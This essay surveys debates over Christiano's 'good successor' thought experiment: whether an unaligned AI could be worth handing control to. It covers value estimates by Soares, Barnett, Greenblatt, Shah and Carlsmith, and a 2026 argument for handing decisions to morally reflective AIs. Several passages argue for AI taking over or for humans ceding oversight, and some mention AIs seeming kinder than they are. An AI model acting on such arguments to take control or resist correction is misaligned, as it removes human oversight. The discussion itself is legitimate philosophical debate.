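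The same commenter distinguished two ways for a successor to be good. A directly good successor does things we value with our part of the universe. An indirectly good successor may do nothing we value here, but handing over to it is correlated with aligned AI gaining control elsewhere. The gardener AI that fills planets with happy creatures is directly good, even if it would never hand its world to anyone. A civilization of musicians whose music bores us could be indirectly good if it belongs to a group whose members hand their worlds to one another.

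Christiano was weakly inclined to care more about indirectly good successors. But he thought the distinction between directly and indirectly good successors was muddled, partly because it depends on how far behind the veil of ignorance you go. If you go far enough to forget your own values, a world full of alien music may count as a success in itself. He suspected that some of the disagreement was only about words.

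Effects on distant civilizations could also be a reason not to hand over control to an unaligned AI. A participant in a later online discussion thought that such an AI would probably influence the rest of the multiverse for the worse, and that this could outweigh any good it did here. Nobody can observe these effects, so they seem a weak reason for or against handing over control.

### A proposal to rerun human evolution

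*Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned AGI?* turns Christiano's thought experiment into something closer to an engineering plan. Its author gave the plan less than a 20% chance of being a good idea. The aim is to create a directly good successor, with values that resemble ours because they arose in a similar way, without relying on exchanges between civilizations.

Researchers would first identify the features of human evolution that matter most for human values, which might include romantic love and the ability to work out what someone else is thinking. They would then train AIs in environments with as many of those features as was practical. If alignment still looked hopeless, they would let the AIs develop beyond human ability, perhaps after breeding them for caution and cooperation. The AIs would then take over before anyone built something worse.

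A common objection to such plans is that human values are fragile. If you removed only our love of novelty, for example, the future might consist of one perfect experience repeated over and over. Christiano accepted that a list of our values may be fragile but thought the process that produced them might not be. He thought it quite possible that fewer than 100 features of human evolution would be enough to recover half the value of a future guided by what humans would want after long reflection.

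An AI half as valuable as an aligned one would fall well short of Christiano's standard for a good successor. But the author was writing for people who put the chance of successful alignment far below 50%. For them, such an AI could still be a better choice than trying for alignment, if people can build it.

Christiano doubted that researchers could evolve a good successor in simulation in time. Simulated creatures wouldn't need 20 years to grow up, or bodies 50 times as heavy as their brains, so researchers could use several orders of magnitude less computing power than a full simulation of evolution would need. But the plan would probably still be slower and more expensive than building an ordinary unaligned AI. Developers might pay three times as much for a better successor, but perhaps not a thousand times as much.

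Each shortcut also makes the process less like evolution. One commenter said that if you replace DNA with something simpler and the ancestral environment with a video game, you are just training a neural network to seem nice and hoping for the best. Another doubted that the result would count as a success unless the standard was very low, and thought ordinary alignment research had a good chance of meeting such a low standard. This commenter also worried that competition would favor AIs without social instincts, even if the first generation had them.

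People with very similar backgrounds can also want very different futures. A commenter gave the example of disagreement over whether simulated minds matter morally. People who think they do might build an endless virtual utopia, which those who disagree would see as the end of humanity and a universe full of worthless computers. The forum where the proposal appeared had people on both sides. This is a problem for Christiano's intuition that goodness doesn't depend on small details, since a small philosophical difference could determine what happens to the whole universe.

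### What the thought experiment was for

Christiano described the swap because he wanted an example of an unaligned AI that people should be as happy to build as an aligned one. He never expected anyone to carry it out. He called it a "hideously intractable" way to make an AI and admitted that the argument was "completely insane". But he thought that if there is at least one good successor, there are probably lots.

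Christiano told 80,000 Hours that the simulations probably don't matter. He cared more about the moral question of how valuable an AI would be if its values came from a range similar to ours. Some readers have nevertheless taken cooperation between civilizations to be his whole case. One wrote in a later online discussion that his argument depended on such cooperation rather than on the AI's own moral value.

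Christiano's preference for indirectly good successors gives this reading some support, but his appeal to compassion depends on how much the AI resembles a civilization that could have been ours, not on any exchange. In the swap, he settles the question of resemblance by assuming that both come from exactly the same range, a condition he said nobody could meet in practice. He still asked how happy people should be with the AIs they can actually build, given only a loose analogy between training and evolution.

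## How much value to expect from unaligned AI, and whether to hand over control

Christiano's guess of 25% for the value of unaligned AI falls between much more extreme estimates. Some people expect almost nothing of value from it, others see no clear loss, and some think it could be worse than extinction.

### Grading the future

In 2022 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, graded possible futures by how well they would use the part of the universe our descendants could reach. A Strong Utopia realizes at least 95% of the potential value. A Weak Utopia falls short of that but is at least as good as a universe full of glorious human civilizations, and a Pretty Good future is at least as good as one full of fairly happy people from 2022. A "Meh" future is worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, and may or may not contain much conscious experience.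 A Weak Dystopia is worse than an empty universe.

| Outcome | Humans without superintelligence | Aliens with superintelligence | Misaligned superintelligence (Soares) | Misaligned superintelligence (a reader) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong or Weak Utopia | 82% | about 3% | almost none | none |
| Pretty Good | 3% | about 40% | almost none | none |
| Conscious Meh | 7% | about 30% | almost none | 10% |
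| Unconscious Meh | 7% | about 20% | almost all | 60% |
| Weak Dystopia | 1% | about 5% | almost none | 30% |

Soares stressed that his numbers were off-the-cuff. The column for humans assumes that nobody conquers them. The column for aliens is derived from his forecast for a humanity that never builds superintelligence, in which aliens take over half the time and a misaligned AI built by aliens takes over 30% of the time. The derivation assumes that such an AI always produces an unconscious future. Soares was far more hopeful about AI that does what people would ideally want. *Solving alignment isn't enough for a flourishing future* cites him as giving a 100% chance of utopia in that case, and argues that under weaker kinds of alignment society would still need the capacity and the will to make the future good.

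Soares is pessimistic about AI because he thinks human values are complex and a mind has to acquire them from somewhere. He thinks humans came to care about strangers because our ancestors depended on more than their kin, couldn't calculate the exact advantage of each kindness, and changed too quickly for natural selection to correct the excess kindness. Training an AI to score well on difficult tasks doesn't recreate those conditions. Soares also suspects that human consciousness depends on an odd shortcut in how our minds work. He gave about a 90% chance that fewer than 1% of hundreds of unrelated superintelligences would be conscious.

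Soares hopes for a universe of strange posthuman minds, so he isn't simply preferring human company. But he says that caring about such minds is a human value, which other species may not share. He guessed that aliens would do better than an empty universe but orders of magnitude worse than even unassisted humans. If an alien future is worth 0.01 on Christiano's scale, it is far below the 0.9 that a good successor needs. So Soares disagrees with Christiano about evolved civilizations as well as trained AIs. He also doubted that bargains between possible worlds would change much, and guessed that each civilization would keep what it has.

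Christiano admits that he is generalizing from one species. His estimate for AI also assumes that its goals are close to random, which other people dispute for opposite reasons.

### Futures worse than nothing

The reader whose estimates appear in the last column was surprised by Soares's confidence that a misaligned AI would produce something empty. Developers often train AI on goals that mean something to people, such as predicting what a human would do, but don't capture what people want. An AI that optimized such a goal very hard might fill the universe with distorted versions of human life. If that future is as bad as a good one is good, a 30% chance of it brings the expected value to about −0.3, well below the value of extinction.

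The suffering-focused commenter on Christiano's essay drew on a 2017 paper by Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor about risks of vast suffering. Sotala and Gloor described two ways an AI could come to ignore the suffering of the minds it uses as workers. Alignment might fail and leave the AI indifferent to suffering in general, or people might succeed in making it care only about humans.

In the second case, the AI might be doing exactly what its operators asked, so someone who cares mostly about suffering can't assume that aligned AI prevents it. But an aligned AI would at least stop causing it if its operators came to care about the AI's workers.

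It is hard to guess how much an AI's workers would suffer. In a discussion of Barnett's post, one commenter doubted that clever minds need pain, since they can foresee damage without it and people mostly avoid pain while pursuing difficult goals. The commenter thought fear and stress were more likely than pain to be useful and could be common in a civilization of AIs.

### A tolerable paperclip maximizer

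One reader of Christiano's essay was much less worried. They would strongly prefer that an AI not kill everyone, but they could be happy that humanity had left a permanent mark on the universe, even if that mark was paperclips. They guessed that they valued a paperclip maximizer's flourishing only a little less than that of their own distant descendants.

Christiano said he had met this view a few times among futurists but thought it was rare. He thought the issue was mostly how much value a universe of paperclips would have. Even if it were halfway between extinction and flourishing, he argued, preventing it would be nearly as important as preventing extinction. The reader answered that it might be 99% of the way to flourishing.

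If the 99% figure were right, a paperclip maximizer would easily pass Christiano's test, and there would be little reason to choose among successors. But the reader gave no argument for the figure, and the disagreement seems to be about basic values. Another commenter found the position hard to understand, since nobody would be left to appreciate the mark.

### Barnett's argument for neutrality

Matthew Barnett's 2024 post defends unaligned AI on the basis of total utilitarianism, the view that the best future contains the most total welfare, whoever has it. On this view, if AIs have welfare and get what they want, it doesn't matter in itself whether they want what humans want or something else, such as paperclips. Barnett considers two reasons why a total utilitarian might still prefer aligned AI.

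The first argument is that unaligned AIs may be less likely to be conscious. Barnett replies that consciousness doesn't look rare. Many people believe octopuses are conscious, although the last ancestor they shared with us was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Leading theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and an AI could process information in the same way. Even a civilization of paperclip makers might enjoy its work, and Barnett doesn't find a desire for paperclips much less worthy than a person's desire for a luxury watch.

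The second reason is that aligned AI may be more likely to fill the universe with happy minds, since some humans want that. Barnett thinks this overestimates how utilitarian humans are, because few people are total utilitarians. Most people who create conscious beings on a large scale do it for another purpose, such as producing meat, and many would rather preserve a natural habitat than use the land for enormous numbers of happy digital minds. He expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. An unaligned AI might care less about preserving nature and want a larger population.

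Barnett quotes Christiano's comparison between AIs and an automated PepsiCo and says he has more sympathy for unaligned AI than Christiano does. He denies that this comes from thinking of AIs as children. He expects AIs to have values similar but not identical to ours, because developers will train them largely on human writing, so he considers the paperclip maximizer a misleading example.

Christiano concludes that, for a total utilitarian, alignment work has very uncertain value and may be roughly neutral. He still supports useful alignment work because it protects people alive now. He opposes long delays for the same reason, since advanced AI might make them much richer and help them live longer.

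### Replies to Barnett

In the comments, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with Christiano that there won't be much valuable experience unless someone sets out to create it. Happiness that arises as a side effect of work or shopping would be tiny compared with what someone could create on purpose.

Greenblatt's argument holds even if most humans aren't altruists. Suppose 90% of wealth belongs to people who compete for status and want beachfront property or the prettiest stars. The other 10% belongs to people who want to run as many good lives as possible on computers. Since the first group has little use for distant computing power, the second can buy it cheaply and may end up with most of it.

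As a rough illustration, suppose a unit of resources produces 1 unit of value when happiness is a side effect and 100 when someone aims for it. A civilization that devotes 10% of its resources to creating good lives then gets 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9 units of value per unit of resources, while one without altruists gets 1. Humanity would have no such advantage over unaligned AIs if the AIs included as many altruists and had equally good ideas about what makes a life worthwhile.

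Barnett answered that an AI's happiness counts just as much even if the AI creates it for selfish reasons. Greenblatt doubted that purely selfish agents would create many new minds, and he thought current training methods would give AIs preferences about outcomes rather than about their own experiences. He added that if he shared Barnett's expectations about how humans and AIs would use resources, he would want to campaign for humanity to hand most resources to a carefully built AI whose moral views people could accept behind a veil of ignorance. This proposal is very close to Christiano's search for a good successor.

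Rohin Shah, who works on AI alignment, argued that people with particular values should usually expect to lose if someone draws a new set at random. Suppose a million value systems are possible and humanity holds a thousand of them, including yours. If an aligned AI weighs humanity's values equally, yours get a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI instead draws *S* value systems at random. The chance that yours is among them is *S*/1,000,000, and if it is, its weight is 1/*S*, so its expected weight is

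(*S*/1,000,000) × (1/*S*) = 1/1,000,000.

The size of *S* makes no difference, and you do a thousand times worse than with aligned AI.

Barnett objected that the wish to create good experiences is so simple that many kinds of mind could arrive at it, so it isn't one value system in a million. He also asked why Shah wasn't equally worried about the next generation of humans, since almost nobody was a utilitarian 500 years ago. Shah said he shares much more background with future humans than with an AI. He thought some humans become utilitarians partly because of pleasure, pain and empathy, and an AI may have none of these. In the usual form of training, a separate process computes the AI's score and then adjusts the AI, which never receives the score as something it could feel.

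Several of Barnett's arguments could also support the opposite conclusion. For example, an AI may lack the human intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism, but it may equally lack the ones that support it. Shah agreed that alignment work could be harmful from a total utilitarian point of view, but objected to using that uncertainty to make readers skeptical of slowing AI down.

Much of the dispute depended on which AIs they had in mind. Barnett meant the AIs that companies would build without much more alignment research, and he expected companies to keep training them to be kind and easy to work with. Shah replied that he might agree with Barnett about such AIs, but would call them the result of fairly successful alignment. In Christiano's terms, an AI that has kind values of its own but doesn't take direction from people is still unaligned. Barnett could therefore be right about that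 AI even if Soares is right about a mind with nearly random goals. Training on human writing makes both Barnett's kind of AI and the distorted versions of human life more likely, and nobody in the exchange could measure either effect.

### Decency and the galaxies

All these estimates concern what an AI would do with the universe. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates that question from how people should treat agents whose values differ from theirs. ("Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip maximizer.) He doesn't discuss Christiano in his main text, but both care about fairness to strangers.

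Carlsmith imagines a group of humans who love paperclips. They obey the law, help their neighbors and spend their own money on paperclips to stack in their yards. A liberal society has no more reason to interfere with them than with stamp collectors. Then they grow richer and more numerous by honest means, until they are on track to control most of the resources in the universe. Everyone else would keep a safe and very large backyard, and the paperclip lovers would turn the rest into paperclips.

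Carlsmith considers that outcome a catastrophic waste. But nobody has killed or robbed anyone, so he thinks it is more like losing a race to settle empty land than being invaded. People may compete for the galaxies, but they don't have the same justification for using force as they do against an AI that attacks them.

Christiano's test would give this future a score near zero, because most of its resources go to waste. The backyards and the group's good behavior would add almost nothing to the score. The test is therefore a poor guide to how people should treat an AI that already exists, though Christiano never meant it to be one.

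Carlsmith takes decency to mean giving some intrinsic weight to what others want. He rejects the extreme version, which simply adds up everyone's preferences, partly because it would require satisfying sadists. He thinks that if people ever design a process to settle humanity's future, they should probably include AIs that are moral patients and already share the world with us. If wanting different things were enough reason to exclude these AIs, it would also be a reason to exclude many humans.

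That would give AIs a share of influence rather than the whole universe. It also gives people a reason to be careful about which AIs they create, since they may owe a share to every AI that is a moral patient. Carlsmith agrees that it would be best not to create such AIs until people are much better prepared, but he worries that people won't wait and will need another plan.

### Why Christiano prefers to wait

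Christiano would strongly prefer aligned AI even if people knew how to build an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor. With aligned AI, people can think for as long as they like about what makes life worth living and still hand over control later. Once they hand it over, they may have no way to take it back.

Christiano saw no sign that people would have good answers before they built powerful AI. The subject also made him nervous, because it lets people hope for the best without much justification. Evidence eventually contradicts most mistaken hopes, but people can hand over control of the world only once.

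Building a good successor therefore remained Christiano's Plan B, and a mediocre successor wouldn't help much. Handing control to an AI worth 0.5 loses as much expected value as a 50% risk of extinction.

A commenter defended alignment work by appealing to option value. Barnett replied that this argument favors the human species for no good reason, since each generation dies and leaves the world to successors anyway. Greenblatt explained that waiting preserves value, from a given person's point of view, only to the extent that humanity will make choices that person would endorse. He believed thoughtful humans would tend to converge on views like his own, so he was more willing to wait than Barnett.

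In his 2023 interview with Patel, Christiano wanted to keep AI development separate from the choice of a successor. He said no company should make that choice, and that he wouldn't be ready to make it himself within the next 100 years. This goes further than his essay, which compares outcomes but says little about who should choose between them. A company could build an AI that passes his test and still have no right to put it in charge.

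### Handing over to reflective AIs

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for eventually giving AIs most high-stakes decisions. The essay, published in the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, doesn't cite Christiano. It borrows the phrase "worthy successor" from Dan Faggella, who contrasts such a successor with an "eternal hominid kingdom".

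These AIs only partly resemble Christiano's good successor. Christiano considered good successors as a fallback if alignment failed, whereas Bentham's Bulldog wants to hand over control only after alignment succeeds. The AIs would also need to be coherent, highly intelligent, good at philosophy and willing to change their values for good reasons, and to prove themselves on smaller decisions first, such as those involved in running a company. One route to handing over control is to give digital minds political rights, after which their numbers alone would eventually put them in charge.

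The case depends on a low estimate of how much value people would create by themselves. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that an undirected, human-led future would have less than 10% of the value of one that AIs optimized for a compromise between reasonable moral views, and that the compromise would have less than 10% of the value of a future optimized for the correct values. Christiano's scale assigns a value of 1 to a human-led future with aligned AI, so a future optimized for the correct values would be worth more than 100. An AI with a 5% chance of producing that future would be worth more than 5 in expectation, even if it otherwise produced nothing of value.

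These are guesses, and Bentham's Bulldog leaves much of the defense to later essays. The arithmetic would also seem to justify a reckless handover, which Bentham's Bulldog rejects. If the best future is worth that much, people have more reason to spend time raising a 5% chance of it to 50%, so Christiano's argument for waiting applies here too.

Christiano and Bentham's Bulldog disagree more deeply about whether people will act on what they learn. Christiano expects humanity to embrace a much wider range of good lives as it becomes wiser. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people who decide it is wrong to eat meat usually go on eating it. They expect most people would also ignore a superintelligent AI that told them to take wild animal suffering seriously. Bentham's Bulldog compares letting humans overrule a wiser AI to letting a beginner veto a chess champion's moves.

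The chess comparison assumes that people can tell who the better player is. But a moral argument may not have a result as a chess game does, and Christiano had warned that developers could optimize an AI to seem more humane than it is. Bentham's Bulldog suggests testing AIs with philosophy benchmarks, asking professional philosophers to judge them, and studying the AIs' inner workings for signs of deception. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests having AIs from rival companies agree on a plan before governments give them power, and making an early handover reversible if possible. A reversible handover would preserve much more option value, but people could reverse it only if the AIs let them.

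Bentham's Bulldog also proposes dividing territory, with humans keeping the solar system and a large share of other resources while AIs direct the rest. That could satisfy people who care mainly about life near Earth, but it wouldn't address Christiano's main concern, which is what happens to the other stars and galaxies.

Both might accept a handover several centuries from now, since Bentham's Bulldog is mostly arguing about whether to hand over, not when. But they expect rapid progress in AI to require decisions faster than humans can make them, which could leave far less time than the century Christiano wanted.
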